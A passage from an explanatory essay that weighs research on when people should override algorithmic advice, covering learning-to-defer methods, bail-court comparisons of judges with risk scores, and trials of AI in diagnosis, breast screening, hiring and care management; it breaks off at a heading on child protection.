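A doctor who makes her own diagnosis before seeing the system's advice can't copy it, and the hospital can record how often she and the system are each right when they disagree. But she may become attached to her first answer, as the radiologists in the knee study seem to have done. Showing her the advice first saves time, but she may accept it without checking it enough, which researchers call automation bias. Advice may also have no effect. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that suggested employment programmes for jobseekers, and the caseworkers largely ignored its suggestions.

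An institution can also limit how far people may depart from the algorithm. Behavioral Scientist describes an experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey in which people predicted how students would rank in their class. Participants were more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its prediction, even by only two percentage points. Those who adjusted it did worse than the algorithm alone but better than people who relied only on their own judgement. Limited control may therefore help when people would otherwise reject the algorithm.

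Another approach is for the algorithm to make no recommendation. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, propose an algorithm that picks out a few facts from each file for a person to consider. For the benefit claimant with the fluctuating illness, it might highlight a doctor's note about her bad days. The official can check the note and combine it with what the claimant says. Highlighted facts come from the file, whereas a language model's summary might contain an invented one.

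The choice of which facts to highlight also carries information. Suppose software highlights a gap in an applicant's work history only if it lasted more than a year. A manager who knows this rule can infer that an applicant with no highlighted gap has had none longer than a year, while a manager who doesn't know it will guess from what is typical. Guo and Spiess show that highlighting designed for the first manager can badly mislead the second, so they recommend designing it for people who take the facts at face value.

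They tested the idea in a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. Choosing up to ten facts for each home reduced the simulated reader's error by more than half compared with showing the same facts every time. It also did better than showing all 43 available facts, because an accurate fact can still move an estimate in the wrong direction. But no people took part, and a real hiring algorithm can't identify with certainty which facts will mislead a manager, because nobody yet knows how the applicant will perform.

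### Sending the difficult cases to a person

An institution could instead give the algorithm the final say in some cases and people the final say in the rest. In the simplest version, a person decides whenever the algorithm's estimated chance of being right is below, say, 75 per cent.

A more elaborate version, called learning to defer, also considers how well the person is likely to do. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) is an early paper on it. Suppose the model is 70 per cent confident about one patient, and the doctor has been right about 80 per cent of similar patients. The system sends her the case if the gain is worth her time. If the model is 60 per cent confident about another patient, but she has been right about only half of similar patients, the model decides. A simple rule that sent her every case below 75 per cent confidence would have sent her both.

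Most systems of this kind treat the person's reliability as fixed, although people get tired. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, use the person's recent results to estimate how reliable she is now. Their method did better than earlier ones on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection, but it requires fairly prompt feedback on whether her decisions were right. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a harder version of the problem, in which feedback from people arrives late and only for some cases.

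### Why confidence fails in unfamiliar cases

Sending cases to people by confidence works if the model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Under deep uncertainty, this may not be true. Many models add up the facts to get a score *s*, then convert it to a probability:

probability of death = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>)

A score of 0 gives 50 per cent, a score of 2 gives 88 per cent, and a score of 5 gives more than 99 per cent. Suppose low oxygen readings raise the score. A patient with the unknown disease may have a lower reading than anyone in the hospital's records, which pushes his score up to 5. The formula then produces its most confident prediction for the patient about whom it has the least evidence. If patients with this disease often survive such readings, the prediction is badly wrong, but the system won't send his case to a doctor.

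Learning to defer can fail in a similar way. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) added noise and blur to images from a glaucoma screening dataset so that they no longer resembled the training data. The learned deferral methods became more erratic, and could hand a person images that the model had classified correctly while keeping those it had misclassified.

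A hospital could add a separate check for patients whose recorded facts are unusual. This would catch the extreme oxygen reading, but it would miss a new disease whose early symptoms look like those of ordinary pneumonia. The system has no record of how well doctors judge the new disease, so it can't estimate whether sending them a case would help. That is another reason to let someone suspend the whole system instead of relying on it to flag each unfamiliar case.

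Behavioral Scientist gives an example of such an intervention from America's first crewed space flights. While John Glenn was orbiting the Earth, the automatic system that kept his capsule pointing the right way began to malfunction and waste fuel. He switched to manual control, then tried the automatic system again before re-entry. It worked, and he made small corrections by hand. On the next orbital flight, Scott Carpenter left both systems running for ten minutes and ran out of fuel during re-entry, but survived. Glenn could step in because he could see the capsule drifting, whereas a doctor can't step in for patients whose cases never reach her.

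### People set the premises and software tests them

People can also handle parts of a decision instead of whole cases, as the policymakers did when Denver chose its police bullet. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate tasks to people and AI in advance, too few for a clear result. The 2026 analysis found better results in experiments with some division of labour, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

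For decisions under deep uncertainty, Jain proposes that an expert and an AI assistant share control of the premises behind the decision. The assistant suggests premises and ways to test them. The expert sets the goals, decides how much evidence is enough and makes the final commitment. Each premise is marked as a draft, contested, committed or rejected. Software blocks any action that depends on a draft or contested premise, unless the expert overrides the block and records the risk.

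Jain's example is a physics teacher who wants a student to understand Newton's third law. The student gets 85 per cent on practice questions, above the teacher's target of 80, but can't explain the law or apply it to swimming. An ordinary assistant might recommend moving on. Under Jain's system, the assistant would identify the premise that a good score shows understanding, mark it as contested, and suggest asking the student to teach the idea back before the teacher decides.

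The hospital policy of filling every bed at once depends on the premise that the new disease resembles influenza. If the first patients stay on ventilators much longer than influenza patients do, the software could mark that premise as contested, and the doctors would have to reconsider the policy or record why they were keeping it. Jain proposes that the assistant raise a challenge only if the answer could change the decision and is worth the delay. With the numbers used earlier, holding beds back is better than filling them whenever the chance that the disease differs from influenza is above 25 per cent. A test that could only move the doctors' estimate from 40 to 60 per cent wouldn't be worth waiting for, because holding beds back would be better at either figure.

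In a dispute about goals, such as the one over infected nurses, the system also prompts people to reconsider their goals or priorities. It suggests an investigation when the dispute is about causes.

Jain reports no trial of the system, but researchers could test his prediction that it would lead to faster decisions of the same quality and fewer mistaken overrides. Blocking an action also takes time that a fire commander doesn't have. Jain leaves open how the software should represent conflicts that people can't resolve. The software could show the hospital which policies depend on giving nurses priority, but someone with authority would still have to choose.

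## Do judges know more than risk scores?

People who would let a statistical rule decide expect judges' overrides to add mostly noise, while people who would share the decision expect them to add private information, meaning facts available to the judge but not to the algorithm. Overrides can add both in the same courtroom, so the question is which has the larger effect. Economists have studied the records of American bail courts to find out.

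### Why bail is a good test

The law gives bail judges an unusually narrow aim. They are supposed to consider whether a defendant will miss court or, in most states, commit a new crime, and to ignore guilt and punishment. American police make over 10 million arrests a year, so there are plenty of cases to study, and court records show within months who missed a hearing or faced a new arrest. In many courts, defendants get whichever judge is working that shift, so judges see similar defendants on average, and differences in their results come mainly from their decisions.

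Bail is an imperfect test. Police miss many crimes and arrest some innocent people, so a new arrest is only a rough measure of a new crime. The law also doesn't settle how many missed hearings would justify jailing one more person. The largest difficulty is that nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

### The missing outcomes

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which outcomes, or "labels", appear in the data. Suppose a judge jails a man whom a risk score rates as safe. The court's records can't show whether he would have absconded, so they can't show whether she was right. Released men with the same score are a poor guide to what he would have done, because she may have jailed him for a reason the score leaves out.

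The near-random assignment of judges offers a way round this. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 112 miss court, and the lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss court. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would have released, the extra 100 people account for the extra 23 missed hearings. So about 23 per cent of the people whom only the lenient judge would release miss court. If the strict judge jails these people while releasing a recognisable group of whom 40 per cent miss court, she is jailing the wrong people.

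### New York's riskiest defendants

The best-known comparison of this kind is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), which used the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. The researchers trained a model to predict missed court dates from the charge, the criminal record and other facts available to the judge, then tested it on defendants left out of the training data.

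The model gave the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants a 62.6 per cent chance of missing court, but judges released 48.5 per cent of them. Of those released, 56.3 per cent missed court and 62.7 per cent committed other new crimes, which suggests that the judges were not picking out the safe ones.

Perhaps the judges knew the risk and were willing to accept it. If so, a stricter judge should start by jailing the riskiest people whom lenient judges release. To check this, Kleinberg and colleagues divided the judges into five groups by leniency. The second most lenient group could have made all its additional detentions from the riskiest 12 per cent of defendants, but only a third came from there. Overall, the stricter judges' detention rate was 13 percentage points higher than the most lenient group's, which reduced missed court dates by 18.7 per cent. They could have achieved the same reduction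 with a rate only 6.3 points higher if they had jailed people in order of predicted risk.

These figures require no guesses about people in jail, because they concern only which released defendants a stricter judge should have jailed. To estimate what would happen if the model ranked everyone, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. In that simulation, the model could reduce missed court dates by 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail 41.8 per cent fewer people without any more missed court dates. The true gains would be smaller if judges had good reasons for detention that the records left out, though the results were similar when the researchers made fairly extreme assumptions about such reasons.

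Kleinberg and colleagues also built a model of the judges, much as Goldberg had done with psychologists. It predicted whether a judge would release someone, without using data on how defendants later behaved. Releasing people in order of their predicted chance of release worked better than the judges' own decisions, so the judges' departures from their usual pattern did more harm than good on average. But the judges weren't overriding the researchers' model, which nobody had used in court, and a few judges could still have had good reasons for their exceptions.

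### Overrides in a mid-Atlantic city

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges overriding a real algorithm. Their paper, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm is a table of points for facts such as age and previous arrests. It recommended detaining the riskiest 16 per cent of defendants and releasing the rest. Judges overrode 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain and 12 per cent of the recommendations to release.

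The judges received reports that included facts the algorithm didn't use, such as the details of the charge, whether the defendant was homeless, and any warnings from a pretrial officer. But the judges generally decided before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, so they learned little from meeting the defendant.

A judge may override an algorithm because she wants to release more people, without disagreeing about who is riskiest. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked how many of the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or faced a new arrest.

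Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so the researchers again used the differences between judges. The algorithm recommended release for 84.5 per cent of defendants. For this group, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those she released. Some judges had released nearly everyone in the group. The researchers drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent, which gave an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8 per cent if everyone in the group went free. They repeated this for other cut-offs. Unlike the example with two judges, this method doesn't assume that a lenient judge releases everyone a strict judge would.

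At the same release rate, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. After adjusting for chance, Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. They calculated that following the algorithm would prevent about 300 cases of misconduct a year without jailing more people.

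They also estimated that 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random, but this claim is less secure. The researchers estimated that 14.7 per cent of all defendants would commit misconduct if everyone were released. The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those committed misconduct. Together, these figures imply that only about 9 per cent of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released, which would make them much safer than the people the judges let go. Another way of making the estimate gives 13.5 per cent for all defendants, which implies a rate of about 2 per cent for those in jail, and that is hard to believe.

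A small error in the estimated misconduct rate for all defendants greatly changes the estimate for jailed defendants, because they are such a small part of the total. If the true rate for all defendants were 16.7 per cent, which is within the usual margin of error, about 21 per cent of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released, and the judges would be doing better than chance. The comparison with the algorithm is more reliable, because judges released most of the people it would have released.

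The main result also held when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent crimes. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, so the judges don't seem to have been accepting more missed hearings to prevent serious crimes. At least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group the researchers examined, whether they grouped cases by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge.

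### What the better judges did differently

The differences between judges weren't just luck, because a judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for chance. Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into those who were likely to do worse than the algorithm and those with a better chance of beating it. The better group reduced misconduct by 1.5 percentage points compared with the algorithm, and the other group increased it by 3.5. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated because the researchers used the same results to form and compare the groups.

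The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and treated the facts it used in much the same way. Experience, politics and having a law degree made no clear difference to which group a judge was in, though former police officers were less likely to be in the better one. To test whether private information mattered, the researchers modelled each group's usual decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. The worse judges did worse than their model, as the New York judges had on average. The better judges outperformed theirs, which suggests they had useful information that the algorithm lacked.

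The worse judges also had private information, but they used it badly. They were less likely than the better judges to release defendants with no telephone or an out-of-state address, although neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to the community, even though these factors did predict misconduct.

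The worse judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a very serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the worse ones reported giving more weight to race, and the better ones to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

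The better judges may have succeeded partly because of the release conditions they chose, and not only because they predicted well. They set money bail less often and ordered supervision, or drug and alcohol conditions, more often. If these measures kept some defendants out of trouble, a judge could reduce misconduct without predicting any better who was dangerous. That would still be a good reason to involve her, but a court could also let the algorithm decide who goes free and ask her to choose the conditions.

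A court can't easily restrict overrides to its best judges. Judges' backgrounds are little help in identifying who beats the algorithm, and estimates of each judge's performance are generally too imprecise. To find out, the court would have to follow each judge over many more cases.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Evidence from Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants on their age and criminal history. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. Judges in the trial received this recommendation in randomly chosen cases. The published analysis covers 1,891 first-arrest cases, from about 40 per cent of those enrolled,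 so its results are provisional.

Ben-Michael and colleagues looked at two kinds of mistake: imposing cash bail on someone who wouldn't commit a new crime if released on a signature bond, and giving a signature bond to someone who would. They couldn't count every unnecessary cash bail, but they could compare cases with and without the tool. Because the trial assigned cases at random, both groups should contain about the same proportion of people who wouldn't reoffend. So if judges with the tool gave signature bonds to 20 more of these people, they must have imposed unnecessary cash bail on about 20 fewer. The researchers found that the tool didn't significantly reduce either kind of mistake.

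The tool never made decisions alone in the trial, so its accuracy is harder to establish. A 2024 version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues reports 943 cases in which judges didn't see the tool's recommendation. In those cases, judges gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the tool recommended cash bail, and the researchers could see what these people did next. The judges also imposed cash bail on 89 people for whom the tool recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows how those 89 would have behaved on one.

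Suppose that 60 of the 195 committed new crimes. The tool would have been right about those 60 and wrong about the other 135, so it would have made 75 more mistakes than the judges about these 195 people. If none of the 89 would have reoffended, the tool would have been right about all of them and made 14 fewer mistakes than the judges overall. If all 89 would have reoffended, it would have made 164 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated limits of this kind and narrowed them using the other half of the trial.

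They found that the tool alone would impose substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did. For new crimes, the tool's total number of mistakes was clearly higher than the judges' only for some groups, including non-white defendants. The 2024 version of the paper also reports that the tool made significantly more mistakes for missed court dates and violent crimes. Llama 3, a now outdated open language model, was also harsher than the judges when given the same facts.

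### How both results could be true

Angelova and colleagues compared judges and their algorithm at the same release rate. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, while the judges imposed it in about 25 per cent. The same tool can win the first comparison and lose the second, as it does in this invented example with 1,000 defendants, of whom 250 would commit a new crime if released without bail:

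| Who decides | Cash bail | Unnecessary cash bail | New crimes after release | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 170 | 170 | 340 |
| Tool, at the judge's rate | 250 | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Tool, at its own cut-off | 360 | 230 | 120 | 350 |

The tool is better than the judge at identifying risky defendants, but its designers chose a harsher cut-off. If a new crime is twice as bad as an unnecessary cash bail, the tool does better even at that cut-off, with a total harm of 230 + 2 × 120 = 470, against 510 for the judge. The published results from Dane County don't compare the Public Safety Assessment with the judges at equal rates, so they don't show which ranks defendants better.

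Ben-Michael and colleagues examined how their result depends on how bad an unnecessary cash bail is compared with a new crime. The judges were clearly better than the tool only if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad. At lower ratios the result was unclear, and the tool was never clearly better. At a ratio of 1.78, cash bail does more good than harm only when the chance of a new crime is above 64 per cent (1.78/2.78). Only about a quarter of the defendants in the study committed a new crime, so probably few of them had such a high risk. Anyone who accepts that ratio should therefore object to most cash bail, whoever imposes it, and a tool that recommends it for more than a third of defendants is bound to do badly.

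The tools may also differ in quality. The mid-Atlantic city developed its algorithm using data on local defendants and updated it several times. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) argues that algorithms in criminal justice often fail because people build them badly, and that some have been no more accurate than judges. A good judge could therefore reasonably overrule one tool and follow another.

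The studies don't measure quite the same decision either. Angelova and colleagues counted defendants who couldn't pay bail as detained, while Ben-Michael and colleagues grouped together everyone given cash bail, including people who paid and went home. The Dane County study is randomised and needs fewer assumptions. The mid-Atlantic study has about twenty times as many cases, but its results depend on extrapolating to defendants whom judges rarely released.

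Neither study supports the usual arrangement, in which every judge receives a score and may override it freely. In Dane County, the score didn't make judges more accurate, and in the mid-Atlantic city, judges' overrides made outcomes worse. The mid-Atlantic results favour limiting overrides, at least for most judges, while those from Dane County favour a less harsh cut-off or not using the tool.

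### Parole officers in Georgia

Overrides look better in a study of parole. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined people who left Georgia's prisons on parole between 2013 and 2015. An algorithm scored each person from 1 to 10 and recommended standard, high or specialised supervision, and officers could choose a different level. The study focused on 8,352 people whose scores were close to a boundary between levels, and relied on the random assignment of officers to parolees. Powell works for the state department that employs the officers.

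When officers chose closer supervision than the algorithm recommended, fewer parolees were arrested again within three years. When they chose lighter supervision, rearrests did not change significantly. Assamidanov and Powell suggest that officers sometimes notice things the algorithm misses, and that lenient overrides can save effort without increasing crime.

But closer supervision might reduce reoffending whoever receives it. To show that the officers had useful private information, researchers would need to find that supervision helped the people the officers picked more than it helped others with the same scores. The result for lenient overrides is also weak evidence that they are harmless, because only 941 people received one, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

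Older research on people's predictions of reoffending isn't encouraging. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a study in which judges in Essex County, New Jersey, predicted the risk of reoffending for 960 defendants in the late 1970s. The judges' predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with what the defendants did over the next 20 years. One study of parole boards found some relation between their predictions and reoffending, and another found many errors.

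### How predictable are judges?

If judges rely heavily on private information, a simple formula shouldn't be able to reproduce their decisions. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. It looked for short decision trees, sequences of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age and earlier warrants, that matched each magistrate's decisions.

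About 18 per cent of the decisions didn't fit any of the good trees for the magistrate concerned. The researchers read 100 of these case files. Some contained clerical errors, but in others the magistrate knew something that the data left out. For example, one defendant said that he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate released him without requiring money. Manchanda and colleagues describe all of these cases as noise in the data, but defenders of overrides call facts like this private information, and Meehl had such exceptions in mind when he wrote about the broken leg.

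After the researchers removed the unexplained cases, a short decision tree reproduced at least 85 per cent of the remaining decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. This overstates how predictable the magistrates were, because the removed cases were the hardest to predict. Still, much of what they did could be written as a simple rule.

However, each magistrate would have a different rule. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76 per cent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. The study has no data on what defendants did afterwards, so it can't show whose rule was best. But if two magistrates would treat similar defendants differently for no reason in the case, at least one is adding noise.

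### A trial that could settle the dispute

A court could find out whether its judges know more than its risk scores show with one change to its procedure. It would set the tool's cut-off so that the tool recommends release for as many people as the judges release. Judges would decide every case as they do now, but a lottery would free half of the defendants whom the judge wants to jail and the tool recommends releasing, on the court's usual release conditions.

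The lottery would never jail anyone a judge wanted to free. The court already sees what happens to people the judge releases against the tool's advice, and the lottery would supply the missing outcomes for some of the people the tool would release but the judge would jail. Suppose there are 500 disagreements of each kind. If 24 per cent of the people only the judge would release commit misconduct, compared with 16 per cent of those the lottery frees, following the judge in all 1,000 cases would lead to misconduct by about 120 people, and following the tool would lead to misconduct by about 80. If the percentages were reversed, the judges would be adding useful information.

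If judges and the algorithm disagreed in 18 per cent of cases, the override rate in the mid-Atlantic city, the court would need about 5,600 cases to reach 1,000 disagreements. It would need many more to compare individual judges. Some of the people freed by the lottery would commit crimes, and the court would have to justify their release to the victims. But if Angelova and colleagues are right, courts already jail many people who are safer than those they release.

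Judges should record a decision both before and after they see the recommendation, because a recommendation can change what they do without giving them any new information about the defendant. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, perhaps by changing the consequences of a decision for the judge. The court should also decide beforehand how bad each kind of mistake is, so that nobody can choose weightings that favour their side after seeing the results.

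Finally, judges should write down their reason for each override before anyone knows how it turned out. Researchers could then compare overrides based on a checkable fact, such as a jail record showing that the defendant was in custody the day he missed court, with overrides based on the judge's impression of him. If only the overrides based on checkable facts improved the results, the court could keep those and stop the rest.

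## Medicine, hiring, admissions and child protection, where the right outcome is harder to measure

Bail courts can count missed hearings within months, but other institutions often can't measure the outcomes they care about. A hospital can check a diagnosis more easily than it can judge a treatment plan. An employer knows how long its workers stay but knows less about how well they treat customers, and a university may have no agreed definition of the right entering class.

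If algorithms do well mainly because researchers fit them to measured outcomes, their advantage over people should shrink as outcomes become harder to measure. The evidence so far doesn't show a steady decline. But an algorithm trained to predict a poor measure may look better than people who were aiming at something else.

### Doctors and AI on written cases

Of these decisions, diagnosis comes closest to having a right answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested 70 American doctors on written cases, using a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with the doctor's. One group scored 75 per cent using ordinary reference works, then 82 per cent after consulting the AI system. A second group saw the system's analysis before answering and scored 85 per cent. The system alone scored 87 per cent, which wasn't significantly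 different from the scores of the doctors who used it.

The system's second opinions may not have been independent. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases and found that all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the system's supposedly separate analysis in 3 per cent of cases when the system went first and 48 per cent when the doctor did. Part of the gap may be because doctors who went second tried to add something new. But the system's analysis was probably also influenced by the diagnoses of doctors who went first, which would make it less likely to expose their mistakes.

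A citation can also make doctors more likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with a language model's help. When the model was right and the physician wrong, physicians adopted its answer 34 per cent of the time without a supporting citation and 77 per cent with one. But when the model was wrong and the physician right, a citation reduced the share who kept their own answer from 92 to 35 per cent.

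If the citations caused these changes, each citation raises the chance of a good correction by 43 percentage points and the chance of a bad one by 57. Citations would then improve accuracy only if the model is right in more than 57 per cent of the cases where exactly one of the two is right. A hospital could check whether this is true for its own patients before turning citations on.

In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) compared two senior doctors with OpenAI's o1, now an old model, using the records of real patients at a Boston emergency department. The doctors and the model read the same notes and listed possible diagnoses. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who had written them. According to epocrates, the published version covers 76 cases. At triage, when staff knew least, the model found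 the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1 per cent of cases, compared with 50.0 and 55.3 per cent for the doctors. In the earlier version, which had 79 cases, the gap narrowed as more information arrived. By the time patients were admitted, the model scored 79.7 per cent and the doctors 75.9 and 68.4.

Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the study tested second opinions, not the treatment of patients in real time. The doctors in the comparison also worked from the notes, so they couldn't use anything they might have noticed at the bedside.

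### Breast screening with real patients

In the largest of these trials, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to ordinary or AI-supported screening. Two radiologists read every scan in ordinary screening, while in AI-supported screening an AI system decided whether a scan needed one reader or two and helped the radiologists look for cancer. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that the AI-supported screening cut the radiologists' reading by 44 per cent.

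Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without. Screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups.

| Study | Material | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | Written cases | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Brodeur and colleagues, at triage | Records of real patients | 50–55% | Not tested | 67% |
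| Gommers and colleagues, sensitivity | Real patients | 74% | 81% | Not tested |

Sensitivity can be misleading even for an outcome as definite as cancer. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus "interval" cancers, which doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Combined with the sensitivities, these rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. So the AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women found at screening, but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers.

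Some of the additional cancers might have appeared years later, in which case finding them early could save lives. Others might never have caused any harm, and for those women, screening led only to unnecessary treatment. The difference in interval cancers was small enough to be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that AI can save radiologists' time without missing more cancers, but only longer follow-up can show whether fewer women die.

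An article described by epocrates argues that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors, even doctors who use AI, at five basic cognitive tasks. Two of its four authors have commercial positions in autonomous care. The Swedish trial can't settle whether the article is right, because it didn't include a group for whom AI decided alone.

### From diagnosis to treatment

In written tests by Brodeur and colleagues, AI had a larger advantage in treatment than in diagnosis, even though a treatment plan is less well-defined because it depends on what the patient wants and how much risk she will accept. This suggests that the advantage of AI does not always shrink as decisions become less well-defined.

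Researchers gave o1-preview, an early version of o1, five patient-management cases from a trial of 92 doctors by Goh and colleagues (2025), *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. The model's median score was 86 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for doctors using GPT-4 and 34 per cent for doctors with ordinary resources. On six diagnostic cases from another study, it scored 97 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for doctors with GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without. Eleven cases are too few to show that AI is generally better at treatment than diagnosis. The answers were also scored against lists of points drawn up by experts, so a model that writes long, thorough answers may earn points for things a busy doctor knows but doesn't write down.

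Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, show how much work such a scoring system involves. They rebuilt 100 cases from questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists. Panels of three physicians then rated 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9 according to whether the likely benefit exceeded the likely harm. A plan loses points for including inappropriate actions and for leaving out appropriate ones. Its score is:

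score = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*)

Here *P* is the share of the plan's recommendations that are appropriate, and *R* is the share of appropriate actions that the plan includes, with more serious matters counting for more. A plan with no mistakes that covers only half of what matters has a *P* of 1 and an *R* of 0.5, and scores 0.67.

In April 2026, 101 generalist doctors each wrote plans for six of these cases, two with ordinary resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. The doctors did better when they could use AI, but still scored lower than many AI systems alone. They often left out GPT-5.4's good suggestions. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the doctors had added all its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they actually did, and higher than GPT-5.4 as they had used it.

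But adding every suggestion may not be best for a real patient, who can attend only so many appointments and follow only so much advice. The raters also ignored costs. The scoring counts a severe harm as 24 times as important as a mild one. Wu and colleagues chose that ratio because it kept the ranking of AI systems stable, and patients might choose a different one. The results usefully show who came closest to a panel of specialists, but nobody followed patients to see which plans left them healthier.

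### Predicting cost in place of illness

Sometimes an institution has plenty of reliable data on the wrong outcome. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care. Care for sicker people usually costs more, and insurers record every bill, so cost seemed a convenient proxy for medical need.

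The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients tended to cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. Suppose a white patient who costs $9,000 a year and a Black patient who costs $7,200 are equally ill, and the programme accepts anyone whose predicted cost is above $8,000. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will exclude the Black patient.

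At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise the proportion of patients receiving extra help who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Doctors helped decide who entered the programme, but their choices removed only a small part of the bias. Retraining the algorithm reduced the bias more. When the researchers had it predict active chronic illnesses instead of cost, the share of Black patients in the highest-scoring 3 per cent rose from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent.

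Illnesses recorded in a patient's file are closer to what the programme was for, but they are still a proxy, because someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. The example counts against letting an algorithm decide merely because it predicts well, and against assuming that a person with the final say will notice when it predicts the wrong thing.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

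Employers also have to choose which outcome to measure. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs such as data entry and call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone they wanted. Workers hired after the firms introduced the test stayed about 15 per cent longer.

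The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. Green applicants who were passed over at first and hired later also tended to stay longer than the lower-rated people hired ahead of them. If the managers had mostly been using good private information, the people they hired as exceptions should have stayed longer than they did.

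Length of stay is a reasonable measure in jobs where people leave quickly and each replacement needs training. But a manager may choose an applicant rated yellow because she will be patient with customers or can work nights. She may also be good enough to leave for a better job after six months. The study had data on output per hour for some workers and found no sign that exceptions were more productive. That partly answers the objection, but output per hour doesn't measure whether a caller got the right answer or whether a worker helped her colleagues.

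The study therefore supports limiting exceptions if the employer mainly wants people to stay. It doesn't show whether the test is fair to the applicants it rates red, since most of them aren't hired and nobody sees how they would have done.

### Wrong scores in child protection

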